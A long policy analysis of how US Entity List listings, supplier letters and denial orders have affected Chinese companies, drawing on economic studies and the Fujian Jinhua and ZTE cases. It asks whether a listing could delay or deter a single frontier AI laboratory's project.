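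The study found no significant change in profit or in solvency, a measure of whether a company can meet its long-term debts. This is weaker evidence of resilience than it seems, because the sample excluded companies with less than three years of accounts after their listing, including any that closed quickly. The authors acknowledge this and say they could not tell companies that had failed from those that had only stopped reporting. The profit estimate presumably also leaves out loss-making years, because it uses the logarithm of profit and a loss has no logarithm.

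To compare industries, the researchers used a version of the method suited to small groups and followed companies for only three years after listing. Revenue fell in every industry group, but it fell sooner at makers of electronics and computers, which rely heavily on American components. Computer companies cut their workforces within a year, while the average company in other industries did not. Costs rose at electronics companies and fell outside the electronics, computer and electrical industries. Each group had a few dozen companies at most, and the researchers' ranges show only how much the estimates vary with the choice of comparison companies.

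### Where the revenue may have gone

Some of the missing revenue may have moved to related companies. Suppose the listed drone maker's owners set up an unlisted company, which took over 20 million yuan of its sales. The method would still show a loss of 30 million, but the owners would have lost only 10 million. Albertson and colleagues say in a footnote that they could not systematically observe whether listed firms created related companies to get around the restrictions. Their conclusion that listed firms had few ways of doing so therefore goes further than their data allow. Sales at Nettrix, the server maker that former Sugon employees founded, would not have appeared in Sugon's accounts.

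The researchers' result applies to middle-sized companies. Before listing, the average company in the sample had revenue of about 700 million yuan and some 640 employees. Huawei's revenue was more than a thousand times that, so the researchers must have left out companies that large or capped their figures.

Hayakawa and Yang studied companies traded on the Shanghai and Shenzhen stock exchanges from 2015 to 2022 and found no significant change in total income in the year a company was added to the Entity List or the year after. One reason for the difference may be that a publicly traded company normally publishes accounts for its whole group, so moving sales to a subsidiary would not reduce its reported revenue. Such companies can also raise money more easily. Government subsidies helped them too, rising by around 23 percent in the year they were added to the list, compared with subsidies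 to similar companies not on it.

Their method could also have hidden a real loss. Hayakawa and Yang counted a company as sanctioned if it belonged to the same business group as an organization on the list, even if BIS had not named it. Under the rules at the time, some of those companies could buy American goods as before. Including them would pull the average effect toward zero.

The two results therefore conflict less than they seem to. Middle-sized companies that BIS named probably lost a good deal of business, part of it to related companies, while large groups with access to the stock market and state money suffered little harm to total sales in the first year or two. The size of the loss at the named companies is still very uncertain, given the possible error with logarithms and the small share of listed firms in the data.

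### Fewer patents, or more?

Several economists have used patents instead of revenue to judge whether a listing slowed a company's technical work. *Technological Decoupling?*, a World Bank working paper by Cao, de Nicola and colleagues (2024), compared companies that BIS listed between 2013 and 2019 with unlisted ones in the same sector that had similar patent histories. Listed companies filed 9.9 percent fewer patents than they otherwise would have. The fall was 14.0 percent when the researchers gave more weight to patents that later inventors cited often (they converted both figures from logarithms). Using a method that handles different listing dates more carefully, they found a fall of about 24 percent in total patents, so the size of the effect is uncertain even within this study.

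The fall came entirely from companies that had previously worked with inventors in the United States. Among companies that filed any patents in a given year, those with American collaborators filed roughly 16 percent fewer after listing, while those without showed no significant change. Listed companies also had fewer American inventors on the patents they filed. A listing doesn't prohibit joint research, but an American partner would need a license to share controlled technology, and many partners probably decided the collaboration was no longer worth the risk.

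Cao and colleagues estimated almost no fall in total patent applications among companies in the top tenth of their industry by past patents, although these companies' applications abroad still declined. Companies in sectors where China was closer to the American level also did better. These findings are a problem for the Entity List because BIS often chooses the leading company in a field.

Anwar, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Export controls and innovation performance*, reached the opposite conclusion, that listing stimulated innovation at the listed companies and across their industries. The effect was strongest at companies that had relied heavily on American imports and at those that sold only in China. A company that has lost an American supplier has a reason to develop its own version of the product, so both results could be true of different firms.

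A Chinese study found a larger increase, according to South China Morning Post's *US sanctions boost China’s R&D investment and output in some hi-tech fields*. Researchers led by Liu Lanjian, of Chang'an University in Xi'an, examined nearly 1,000 high-tech companies from 2010 to 2020 and attributed an average rise of 57.6 percent in patent applications to US sanctions. BIS had listed only a few hundred Chinese organizations by the end of that period, so many of these companies cannot have been on the list. The team also found that innovation had become much more expensive.

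Patent counts are a weak measure of invention in China. Local governments have often paid companies to file patents, and companies can respond by filing many minor ones. If subsidies rise after a listing, as Hayakawa and Yang found, the number of patents could go up without the company's technology improving. Weighting patents by citations helps with this problem, and the loss in the World Bank study was larger with that weighting.

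### Research spending

Hu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment*, studied publicly traded manufacturers and found that being added to the Entity List raised research intensity by 16.58 percent in the following year. Research intensity is usually research spending as a share of a company's assets or sales. The increase was larger at state-owned companies and at those that Chinese industrial policy favored, but it had little or even a negative effect on innovation output.

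Hayakawa and Yang argue that such ratios can mislead. They found no significant change in research spending itself, while total assets fell by about 6 percent. For example, a company with assets of 1 billion yuan that spends 50 million on research has a research intensity of 5 percent. If its assets fall to 940 million and its research budget stays the same, its intensity rises to 5.3 percent.

That arithmetic explains a rise of only about 6 percent in the ratio, well short of 16.58. The fall in assets also disappeared when Hayakawa and Yang tried another version of their method. They say Hu and colleagues found that research spending rose along with the ratio, but did not correct for the kinds of companies BIS tends to list. That criticism seems stronger than the one about ratios, since companies that already received large subsidies were more likely to be listed and may have been expanding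 their research anyway. The later journal version, *Technology Sanctions and Firm R&D* (2026), again reports no increase in research spending.

The terms of a listing also affected how companies coped. Those facing a presumption of denial received more subsidies, while those whose applications BIS reviewed case by case built up their inventories, probably in case the terms became stricter. Subsidies or stockpiles could keep a research program going for a while, but they would not replace an American product that nobody in China could make.

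A company may also spend more on research without making faster progress, for example if it has to develop a substitute for a component it used to buy. Hu and colleagues' finding that inputs rose without more output is consistent with this.

The best evidence that American restrictions can stimulate Chinese research comes from a country-wide control. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies a 2007 rule that restricted exports to China of certain goods with military uses. The US government had planned to cover 77 product categories but dropped 18 after a review. The researchers could therefore compare Chinese importers of the restricted goods with importers of the dropped goods, a better comparison than most studies of the Entity List can make.

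Affected companies' research spending rose by 49.1 percent and their patent applications by 41.3 percent. Chinese suppliers of the restricted goods more than quadrupled their patent applications in related technologies. Affected companies' imports of the restricted goods from all countries together fell by 55.4 percent, so they did not simply switch to other foreign suppliers. But the rule covered particular goods for military use, whoever the buyer was, while a listing restricts one company's access to nearly everything American. A Chinese manufacturer has far less reason to develop a substitute for a single listed company than for a whole market that has lost its American supplier, where it would have many potential customers.

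### American suppliers and their replacements

*Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), published by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, covers American companies whose Chinese customers BIS had placed on the Entity List, the Unverified List or a list of military end users. Over the 20 days after an announcement, the suppliers' share prices fell by 2.5 percent relative to what the wider market would have predicted. The average supplier lost $857 million in market value, and all 156 suppliers together lost about $130 billion.

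The total is an estimate of investors' expectations, and investors may have been worried about future restrictions as well as the sales already lost. But the suppliers' revenue also fell by 8.6 percent and their employment by 6.6 percent, compared with similar exporters to China. They paid more for bank loans but did not significantly cut investment.

The fall in revenue is surprisingly large, because Chinese companies made up only about 9 percent of these suppliers' customers, and most of those were not on any list. The Chinese customers may have been bigger buyers than the rest. The suppliers also gave up business that the law still allowed, ending 50 to 75 percent more relationships with unlisted Chinese customers than comparable exporters did and forming at least 60 percent fewer new ones in China. Crosignani and colleagues think the suppliers feared that these customers would pass goods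 to a listed company or be listed next. In the three years after a listing, the suppliers did not make up for the losses with new customers in the United States or allied countries.

The effect on American innovation is less clear. Anwar and colleagues found that innovation fell at the listed companies' US suppliers. Cao and colleagues looked at all American companies in the affected technology fields and found no overall change. However, the companies that had worked with Chinese inventors filed about 5 percent fewer patents.

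Marco Macchiavelli, who co-wrote the New York Fed study, has argued that export controls hurt American companies. A reply in CSIS's *Do Export Controls Erode the United States’ Lead—Or Protect It?* accepts that the costs are real but says that what matters is how American companies stand relative to their competitors. On this view, a lost sale to Huawei is minor compared with the danger that foreign suppliers fill the gap and help China reach the frontier sooner.

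Economists have also measured whether other suppliers filled the gap left by American ones, and here too their findings differ. Crosignani and colleagues found that Chinese companies on the BIS lists replaced lost American suppliers with Chinese ones, so their total number of suppliers hardly changed. Revenue also rose at non-American companies that already supplied them, especially in countries allied with the United States. However, the number of suppliers does not show whether the new ones' products were as good, and the foreign suppliers' revenue included sales to other customers.

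Customs records provide more direct evidence for Japan. *The impact of US export controls on firms' export behavior* (Jinji, Ito and Matsuura, 2025) uses them to follow Japanese companies' shipments to Chinese buyers that BIS had listed by the end of 2022. Those shipments fell significantly, and the exporters sold more to unlisted Chinese companies. On average, then, the Japanese companies in the study did not replace American companies as suppliers to the listed buyers. Some of the goods may have contained enough American technology to need a license, and some exporters were probably just being careful.

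### Why the answers differ

The studies of listed firms differ in whom they counted and when.

| Study | Companies counted as listed | Period | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albertson and colleagues | 149 named companies, public and private | Accounts for 2012–2024 | Much lower revenue, fewer employees |
| Hayakawa and Yang | Publicly traded companies in listed groups | Accounts for 2015–2022 | No change in income or research spending |
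| Hu and colleagues | Publicly traded manufacturers | Accounts for 2013–2022 | Higher research intensity, little or no gain in output |
| Cao and colleagues | Companies with patents, including affiliates | Listings of 2013–2019 | Fewer patents |
| Anwar and colleagues | Blacklisted Chinese companies | 1997–2021 | More innovation |

Most of these years came before the country-wide chip controls of October 2022. If an economist repeated one of these studies with companies listed today, the gap between listed and unlisted buyers of AI chips should be smaller, because those controls also restrict the unlisted ones.

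A listing can also affect the comparison companies, which distorts the estimate. If 10 million yuan of the unlisted drone maker's growth came from customers who had left its listed competitor, the unlisted company would otherwise have reached only 130 million. The listing would then have truly cost 20 million yuan, and the method would overstate that by half. The extra Japanese goods that went to unlisted Chinese companies would have a similar effect.

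Other spillovers instead hide part of the harm to a listed company, because researchers subtract any decline among the comparison companies. American suppliers dropped unlisted Chinese customers, which would have hurt some of those companies. Cao and colleagues found that unlisted Chinese companies filed nearly 7 percent fewer patents when BIS listed an important company in their field. Nobody has yet measured all these spillovers together, so it is unclear whether the published estimates are too high or too low.

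### Applying this to AI laboratories

None of these economists measured what an AI model can do, and their usual measures (patents, revenue and research spending) are poor substitutes. A laboratory can publish an important method without patenting it, and its revenue depends on prices and marketing as well as on the quality of its models. Research spending is a better measure, but much of an AI laboratory's spending goes on computing, so a listing that made computing more expensive could raise spending while the amount of research fell.

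The revenue losses at computer and electronics companies are probably a poor guide to what a language-model developer would lose. Those companies build American parts into their products and may have nothing to ship without them. A language-model developer needs chips too, but until November 2026 it could rent them abroad, and it can keep selling access to a model it has already trained.

The findings on subsidies and suppliers are more relevant. City-backed funds invested in Zhipu about two months after it was added to the Entity List, which fits the increase in state support that Hayakawa and Yang found at companies facing a presumption of denial. If American suppliers avoid unlisted Chinese customers after a listing, listing one laboratory could also make it harder for others to buy servers or software, and comparing Zhipu with Moonshot would miss that harm.

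The patent results suggest that a listing would do the most damage to a laboratory that works closely with American researchers, and less to one that mainly reads their published papers, which a listing does not restrict. Zhipu was also a leader in its field, and such companies lost least in the World Bank study. But electronics patents are only a rough guide to language models, so this evidence should carry much less weight than Zhipu's own record.

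Zhipu could not have been in the MITRE sample, which ended with 2024 and required three years of data after listing. Even if 2025 counts as the first year, its accounts for the third will not appear until 2028. Economists would also need several more listed language-model developers to estimate an average.

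## Could a listing be aimed at one dangerous AI project?

The economists' averages cover companies that BIS listed for many different reasons, so they don't show whether a listing could stop or delay one particular foreign AI project that a government feared. BIS has not given that aim as its reason for listing any AI laboratory. The closest precedents date from 2018, when the United States cut off American supplies to two Chinese companies, Fujian Jinhua, which was building a memory-chip factory, and ZTE, which made telephone-network equipment. Jinhua's project stalled for years. ZTE stopped most of its business within a month, but got its suppliers back that summer.

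### The proposal to deter a rival

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang proposed a way for states to deter each other's most dangerous AI projects. Their main concern was superintelligence, AI that vastly exceeds human abilities at nearly all mental tasks. They argued that no superpower would let a rival turn a lead in AI into a lasting advantage. As Hendrycks and Khoja explain in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), it would threaten to sabotage the rival's project before that happened. The proposal is called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

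In "Superintelligence Strategy", Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose deterring dangerous AI projects with the threat of sabotage, and their critics have also focused on sabotage. The paper discusses export controls separately, under nonproliferation. Using the Entity List to deter one project would extend their proposal to a much milder measure.

Some of the criticism still applies. *Refining MAIM*, from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, points out that plans of this kind assume outsiders can monitor AI progress and interrupt it in time to prevent superintelligence. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that they might not be able to see enough to do so. The officials who vote on Entity List additions would have the same difficulty.

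*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that deterrence might hold back the most advanced systems for a while but is unlikely to halt AI progress permanently. It also warns of military escalation, especially if projects become so well protected against cyberattacks that only missiles could stop them. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, is skeptical of the whole approach. A listing carries much less risk of war than sabotage does, and Washington can reverse it. But it is a weaker threat, because a laboratory that loses its American suppliers keeps its buildings, chips and models. BIS also may not list a US person, so a listing cannot address other governments' fears about an American project.

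### Fujian Jinhua

Jinhua began in February 2016 with a plan to make DRAM memory chips. With money from the local government, it built a $6 billion plant in Jinjiang, on China's southeastern coast, according to Bloomberg's *The Chipmaker Caught in U.S. Assault on China's Tech Ambitions* (2018). By October 2018 it had about 1,000 employees and a pilot line producing 5,000 usable wafers a month (a wafer is the silicon disc that a factory cuts into chips). Its deadline for full production of about 60,000 wafers a month was months away. Its technology came from United Microelectronics Corporation (UMC), a large Taiwanese chipmaker.

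On October 30, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of an Entity to the Entity List* (2018) added only Jinhua. According to the newsletter International Trade Compliance Update, the entry covered all items subject to the EAR, with a presumption of denial and no license exceptions.

The U.S. Department of Commerce (2018) said it listed Fujian Jinhua because the company was close to completing a large amount of DRAM capacity, probably with technology of American origin. Commerce said the extra production threatened the long-term survival of American companies that supplied memory for US military systems. A trade lawyer quoted in DW's *US bans sales to Fujian Jinhua* called the move unprecedented. Commerce was acting against what one factory was about to produce, which makes this the closest case to listing an AI laboratory over a model it has not finished.

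Applied Materials' staff left Jinhua the day the United States announced the ban. Two other American toolmakers, KLA-Tencor and Lam Research, recalled their engineers. ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most important machines in a chip factory, pulled out within days and abandoned its work on a second assembly line. UMC suspended the joint research on October 31. One Jinhua engineer told Bloomberg that only Xi Jinping and Donald Trump could save them.

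UMC had sent roughly 300 engineers to Jinhua, and more than 200 of them later went home to Taiwan. Silicon UK's *Chinese Chip Giant Fujian Jinhua To Cease DRAM Production After US Ban* reported that production would stop by March 2019, when imported materials ran out.

Jinhua was an exceptionally easy target. It had one site, still unfinished, and it bought most of its equipment from three American companies. Chip-making machines also need their makers' engineers to install and maintain them, so the factory suffered as soon as those engineers left, even though it still had the machines.

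Jinhua might have lost its partner UMC, and with it much of its technology, even if BIS had never listed it. The Justice Department accused both companies of stealing trade secrets from Micron, the American memory maker, which gave UMC its own reasons to end the partnership. UMC pleaded guilty in 2020, paid a $60 million fine and helped the prosecutors, according to the South China Morning Post.

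The project slowly resumed. In November 2022, Huawei engineers were helping to restart the factory and refit it to make logic chips for Huawei, according to a Nikkei report cited in Lu's *Blacklisted Chinese DRAM maker reportedly producing for Huawei*. By January 2025, six years after its deadline for mass production, Jinhua was still making only small batches of low-grade DRAM for consumer electronics, again with Huawei's support, according to TrendForce's *Chinese Memory Makers, Led by CXMT, Advance in the DRAM Market* (2025), which also cites Nikkei. In November 2025, TechInsights' *JHICC CA4S8G16V 25nm 8Gb DDR4 DRAM Array Process Analysis* (2025) described a Jinhua chip made with a 25-nanometer process that uses DDR4, an older type of memory.

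An American judge acquitted Jinhua of the theft charges in February 2024. The acquittal did not affect the listing, which had rested on other grounds. That December, BIS tightened the entry by adding footnote 5.

China still built a DRAM industry after Jinhua was stopped. In November 2018, analysts at Samsung Securities wrote that most market watchers expected both Jinhua and its Hefei rival, now called CXMT, to be forced out of the business. But by the second quarter of 2026, CXMT had 10 percent of the world market, according to Zhang (2026) in *Chinese memory chipmaker narrows gap to global top three*. Its shares rose more than fivefold on their first day of trading that July, valuing the company at over 3.2 trillion yuan (about $471 billion), Zhang (2026) reported for Xinhua in *IPO, innovation and industry*.

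But BIS never listed CXMT, which could keep buying American goods that Jinhua could not, so CXMT's success can't show that China would have built a DRAM industry with every producer on the list. It does show the limit of targeting one project when another company is working on the same thing. If Washington fears a capability that several Chinese laboratories are close to, stopping one of them may only change which one develops it first.

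### ZTE

ZTE was China's second-largest maker of telecommunications equipment, after Huawei, with sales of 108.8 billion yuan in 2017. In March of that year it agreed to combined penalties of $1.19 billion and admitted 380 violations of the EAR, including a conspiracy to supply American equipment to Iran, illegal shipments to North Korea and 96 acts of obstructing the investigation. The settlement included a seven-year denial order, which would cut ZTE off from American goods. BIS suspended the order on condition that ZTE commit no further violations.

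ZTE then lied about having punished the employees involved. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Order Activating Suspended Denial Order Relating to Zhongxing Telecommunications Equipment Corporation* recounts that ZTE had promised or reported action against 39 people, but did not send the letters of reprimand until BIS asked for evidence. All but one of them had received their 2016 bonuses. ZTE argued that lying would have been irrational, since the penalty "would effectively destroy the Company". BIS rejected this argument and activated the order on April 15, 2018.

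On May 9 ZTE announced that its main operating activities had stopped. *ZTE Ceases Business Operations After US Ban* (Morris, 2018) cites an estimate that 80 to 90 percent of ZTE's products relied on American components, and notes that many of these components had no obvious alternative.

A denial order is harsher than an Entity List entry. After a listing, an exporter can still apply for a license, and Huawei's suppliers had a temporary one for more than a year. The denial order against ZTE suspended its export privileges outright. It covered even ordinary off-the-shelf parts and commercial software, according to the law firm Wiley's *ZTE Export Privileges to Be Reinstated Under Terms of New Settlement Agreement* (2018). Steptoe, another law firm, explained that the order also barred anyone from using an American item to service ZTE's equipment, even if the equipment itself was outside the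 EAR.

The order lasted 89 days. In June ZTE agreed to pay $1 billion, put another $400 million in escrow, replace its management and accept a team of compliance specialists for ten years. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Terminating Denial Order Issued on April 15, 2018* (2018) ended the ban on July 13, after the money had arrived. The bureau could activate a new ten-year denial order if ZTE broke the terms.

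The trade publication RCR Wireless reported that ZTE expected to lose between 7 and 9 billion yuan in the first half of 2018, after a profit of nearly 2.3 billion a year earlier. That is a swing of 9 to 11 billion yuan. The $1 billion fine was roughly 7 billion yuan, so it probably accounted for more of the loss than the weeks without American parts did.

ZTE gave in quickly because the ban was ruinous and the terms were bearable. It had to pay a fine, replace its managers and accept monitors, but it could keep making telephone equipment. BIS could easily confirm that it had paid. A laboratory told to give up its most advanced model would lose what it exists to build, and might prefer to do without American suppliers.

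Politics also shortened the ban. White House adviser Peter Navarro said President Trump had agreed to lift it as a goodwill gesture to Xi Jinping, according to the Reuters story in Lincoln Daily News. Jinhua's managers expected a similar rescue that autumn but did not get one. After these two cases, a laboratory could not easily predict whether Washington would keep up the pressure or drop it for diplomatic reasons.

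### Testing a frontier laboratory

The two cases suggest five conditions for stopping a project by cutting off its supplies. US officials must know the project exists, and they need a company or an address to name. The project must still depend on things the United States controls, and replacing them must take a long time. If the aim is to change what the project does rather than just slow it down, the target must also believe it can get off the list.

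| Condition | Fujian Jinhua, 2018 | ZTE, 2018 | A frontier laboratory in China, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project known | Yes, its backers advertised it | Yes | Usually for a commercial laboratory, perhaps not for a secret one |
| Company or address nameable | One company, one site | One large company and a subsidiary | Yes at first, but staff and models can move |
| Still needs US-controlled inputs | Tools, materials and engineers | Parts for most products | To expand, but much less to use the chips it has |
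| Substitutes slow | Years | No obvious ones for many parts | Huawei chips are scarce and weaker, but available |
| Removal credible | No | Yes, on clear terms | No terms published |

A commercial laboratory is easy to find because it wants customers and announces its models, but its most worrying work may be much harder to see. A training run looks like any other use of a data center, so officials would probably learn about it from intelligence, which they might not want to reveal. They could keep it secret, since BIS can list a company on the basis of risk and publish only a few lines of explanation. But a laboratory that doesn't know what concerned US officials can't tell what it should stop.

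It is easy to name the laboratory on the day of the listing. Jinhua's entry gave one company name, one abbreviation and the address of one industrial park. But Jinhua could not move its factory, whereas an AI laboratory's researchers can join a new company and copy the model's files in a few hours.

An AI project differs most from ZTE and Jinhua in what it needs from abroad. ZTE needed American parts for each new batch of equipment, and Jinhua needed materials every month as well as machines for the unfinished part of its plant. An AI laboratory needs a large number of chips before it starts training, and after that mainly electricity, a few spare parts and its own engineers. A listing could do serious harm before the chips arrive but would have very little effect on that training run afterwards. Officials may have the best evidence that a project is dangerous only when it is well under way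 and the chips have already been delivered.

A listed project would also have better substitutes than Jinhua had. Zhipu has used tens of thousands of Chinese chips, but Huawei cannot meet demand for its AI chips, which it also sells to unlisted laboratories. The shortage would affect a large project more than a small one.

BIS would have to work hardest on the fifth condition. China let American inspectors visit in 2022 because BIS had defined exactly what would prevent a listing and what would reverse the milder penalty. BIS has offered Zhipu nothing similar. Removal from the Entity List takes a unanimous vote, so no single department can promise it. The agencies would need to agree on terms, and on how to check that a laboratory had met them, before threatening it.

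Threatening to list a laboratory would also make the listing less effective, because a sensible laboratory would use the warning to buy as many chips as it could. Jinhua's listing hurt partly because it came without warning, but a government can't deter a project without giving one. DeepSeek has already had months to stockpile chips.

### Letters and addresses

BIS can also target one firm by sending its suppliers private notices known as "is-informed" letters. In April 2026, during the long pause in Entity List additions, Commerce sent such letters to several American makers of chip equipment. The letters stopped some shipments to two plants belonging to Hua Hong, China's second-largest contract chipmaker, as Freifeld reported for Reuters. US officials believed the plants might make China's most advanced chips.

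According to Reuters' sources, Huawei planned to move some of its AI-chip production to Hua Hong, which was preparing to make a few thousand 7-nanometer wafers a month by the end of the year. Hua Hong's contract-manufacturing business publicly described one of the plants, in Shanghai, as making much older chips. The other was not on that business's website and was thought to be under construction. *Commerce Department Seeks To Undercut Chinese AI Sector by Targeting Chipmakers* (2026), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, presents the letters as an attempt to keep China from getting the tools it needs for AI.

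Commerce can send a letter without writing a rule or announcing anything, even three weeks before a presidential summit. It can also target a single building. Letters have also been faster than listings. The letter that kept Intel's chips out of Chinese supercomputers came six months before BIS listed the university that wanted them, and the letter that stopped TSMC from making AI chips for Chinese customers took effect about two months before BIS listed Sophgo.

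But a letter binds only the company that receives it, so Hua Hong may be able to buy its tools from foreign or Chinese companies instead. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a research institute, welcomed the letters but told Reuters that they would work only if they also covered shipments from the toolmakers' overseas subsidiaries. This weakness matters less for the best AI chips, because very few companies design them. If the US government were worried about one data center in Malaysia, letters to Nvidia and the main server makers could cut off most of its supply of new chips within days.

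Letters can also be much broader. In May 2025 BIS used them to stop many sales of chip-design software and civil aircraft parts to China, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Halting Many China-Related Exports, With More to Come, Sources Say* (2025). In 2022, letters to Nvidia and its competitor AMD restricted exports of their best AI chips until BIS turned the restriction into a general rule. More recently, BIS has not always followed its letters with regulations, so a restriction on one project could remain private indefinitely. That would suit a government that wanted to slow the project without a public quarrel, but it would not warn anyone else.

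When BIS lists an address, as it did with three in October 2025, the restrictions apply to anyone who uses it. This would work better against a data center than against a trading company, which can quickly rent another office. A site that draws hundreds of megawatts needs its own power connection and can't move quickly. But an address entry would also restrict other companies in the building, and it would not prevent the laboratory from using a data center elsewhere.

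| Measure | Who must comply | Public? | Main weakness against one AI project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity List entry for a company | Everyone supplying items subject to the EAR | Yes | Staff can move to an unlisted company |
| Entity List entry for an address | Everyone supplying such items to users of the address | Yes | The project can use another site |
| Letter to suppliers | Only companies that receive it | No | Other suppliers can replace them |
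| Denial order | Everyone dealing in items subject to the EAR | Yes | Normally follows a violation of export rules |

BIS based its denial order against ZTE on violations the company had admitted. It could not ordinarily issue such an order just because it considered a laboratory's research dangerous, though a laboratory that had bought smuggled chips might face one.

### How much delay?

The following calculation is illustrative. Its inputs are round numbers, not estimates for any real laboratory.

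Suppose a project needs four times its current computing power, or two doublings. If each doubling takes 9 months, the project waits 18 months. If a listing makes chips so hard to get that each doubling takes 15 months, the project waits 30 months, a delay of one year.

If the project already has the extra chips, there is nothing to wait for, and the delay is zero.

Better algorithms also shrink the delay. Suppose that improved methods allow the same chips to do six times as much useful work each year, and that this progress doesn't depend on hardware. If computing doubles every *d* months, the project reaches its goal after *t* years, when

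2<sup>12*t*/*d*</sup> × 6<sup>*t*</sup> = 4.

Taking logarithms to base 2 gives

*t* = 2 ÷ (12/*d* + 2.58).

*t* is 0.51 years (6.1 months) with a doubling time of 9 months, and 0.59 years (7.1 months) with a doubling time of 15 months. The same listing that delayed the project by a year now delays it by about one month.

| Assumptions | Wait without a listing | Wait with a listing | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
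| Only hardware improves | 18 months | 30 months | 12 months |
| Chips already installed | None | None | None |
| Algorithms also improve sixfold a year | 6.1 months | 7.1 months | About 1 month |
| The same, but the listing slows algorithms to fourfold a year | 6.1 months | 8.6 months | About 2½ months |

The last row includes an effect that the simple version leaves out. Researchers need chips to test new methods, so a laboratory with fewer chips may also find fewer improvements. Even with this effect included, the delay is far less than a year.

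The most generous assumption in the calculation is that a listing stretches the doubling time from 9 months to 15. Country-wide controls already slow down every Chinese laboratory, so a listing may add much less delay, and Zhipu's record fits a small effect better than a large one. If a listing stretched the doubling time only to 10 months, the delay would be two months with hardware alone, and about a week with sixfold algorithmic progress.

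The answer also depends on what US officials fear. The delay in months matters if they fear that a project will cross a fixed level of capability, but the gap at a given date may matter more if they fear falling behind a competitor. After one year, the laboratory with the 15-month doubling time would have about 31 percent less computing power than without the listing. That percentage stays the same however fast algorithms improve, as long as the listing doesn't affect algorithmic progress.

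### Arguments for and against

The case for trying a listing is that it has few drawbacks compared with sabotage and may gain some time. Jinhua lost years, but even a month or two could be useful if the two governments were close to an agreement, or if other developers needed time to prepare their defenses. A public listing would also show the laboratory's government that Washington had noticed the project and objected to it.

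But that message is likely to be unclear, because BIS lists companies for so many reasons. It listed Zhipu over military modernization in general, so neither Zhipu nor Beijing could have taken the listing as a warning about a particular model. A government could avoid this by stating its demand when it lists a laboratory, but the demand would have to be one that the government could check and the laboratory could accept.

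China might also retaliate, as it did in 2025 when it imposed controls on rare earths after a US rule that affected thousands of companies. A single listing would probably provoke a smaller response. But US officials have held back DeepSeek's listing for fear of raising tensions, which suggests that they see a risk in listing even one famous laboratory. In an emergency they might judge that risk differently.

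Others think only country-wide controls have much effect. McGuire (2025) told Congress that measures against named entities "alone cannot keep pace" with China, and that only broad restrictions on chip-making equipment could reliably hold back its chipmaking. The argument applies at least as strongly to AI chips, since a laboratory can get computing power from an unlisted organization. The Bureau of Industry and Security has moved in this direction. Neither the license requirement in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) nor the remote-access rule of November 2026 depends on whether a laboratory is listed.

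A listing can badly hurt a company without a country-wide control. Jinhua and Huawei both suffered heavy losses while their unlisted Chinese competitors could still buy what they needed. McGuire himself also wanted BIS to update the Entity List. His argument for country-wide controls is much stronger for AI laboratories than for factories, because laboratories can rent computing power, while factories mostly cannot rent their machines.

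A country-wide control is a poor way to influence one project. A laboratory that abandoned a dangerous model would face the same restrictions as one that carried on, so it would gain nothing by stopping. Defenders of broad controls can reply that the aim is to limit China's total computing power, which doesn't require any laboratory's cooperation. That aim is reasonable, but it is different from deterring one project.

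The third view is that listings drive projects into secrecy and self-reliance. American Affairs (2026) describes a mature Chinese chip-equipment industry, one part of which is led by Huawei and includes thousands of affiliated companies. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?* that the United States cannot stop frontier AI from spreading through export controls. A listed laboratory has a strong reason to design its next system around Chinese chips, which would leave Washington with little to withhold from it.

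Jinhua does not fit this view well. It had state money, a national plan behind it and eventually Huawei's help, but after six years it was making only small batches of an old product. China's most successful DRAM company had stayed off the list. Self-reliance is slow and expensive for a chip factory but much quicker for an AI laboratory, which can buy Huawei's chips and rewrite its software to run on them.

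Secrecy is the more serious worry, because deterring a project depends on seeing it. Chinese supercomputer centers stopped submitting their best machines to the world ranking while controls were tightening. If a laboratory buys nothing American, American inspectors have no shipments to follow. Commercial laboratories still have good reason to stay visible. Zhipu, for example, kept releasing and selling its models after BIS listed it. A military project has no customers to attract and was probably hidden before any listing, and its managers have had years to plan to do without American suppliers.
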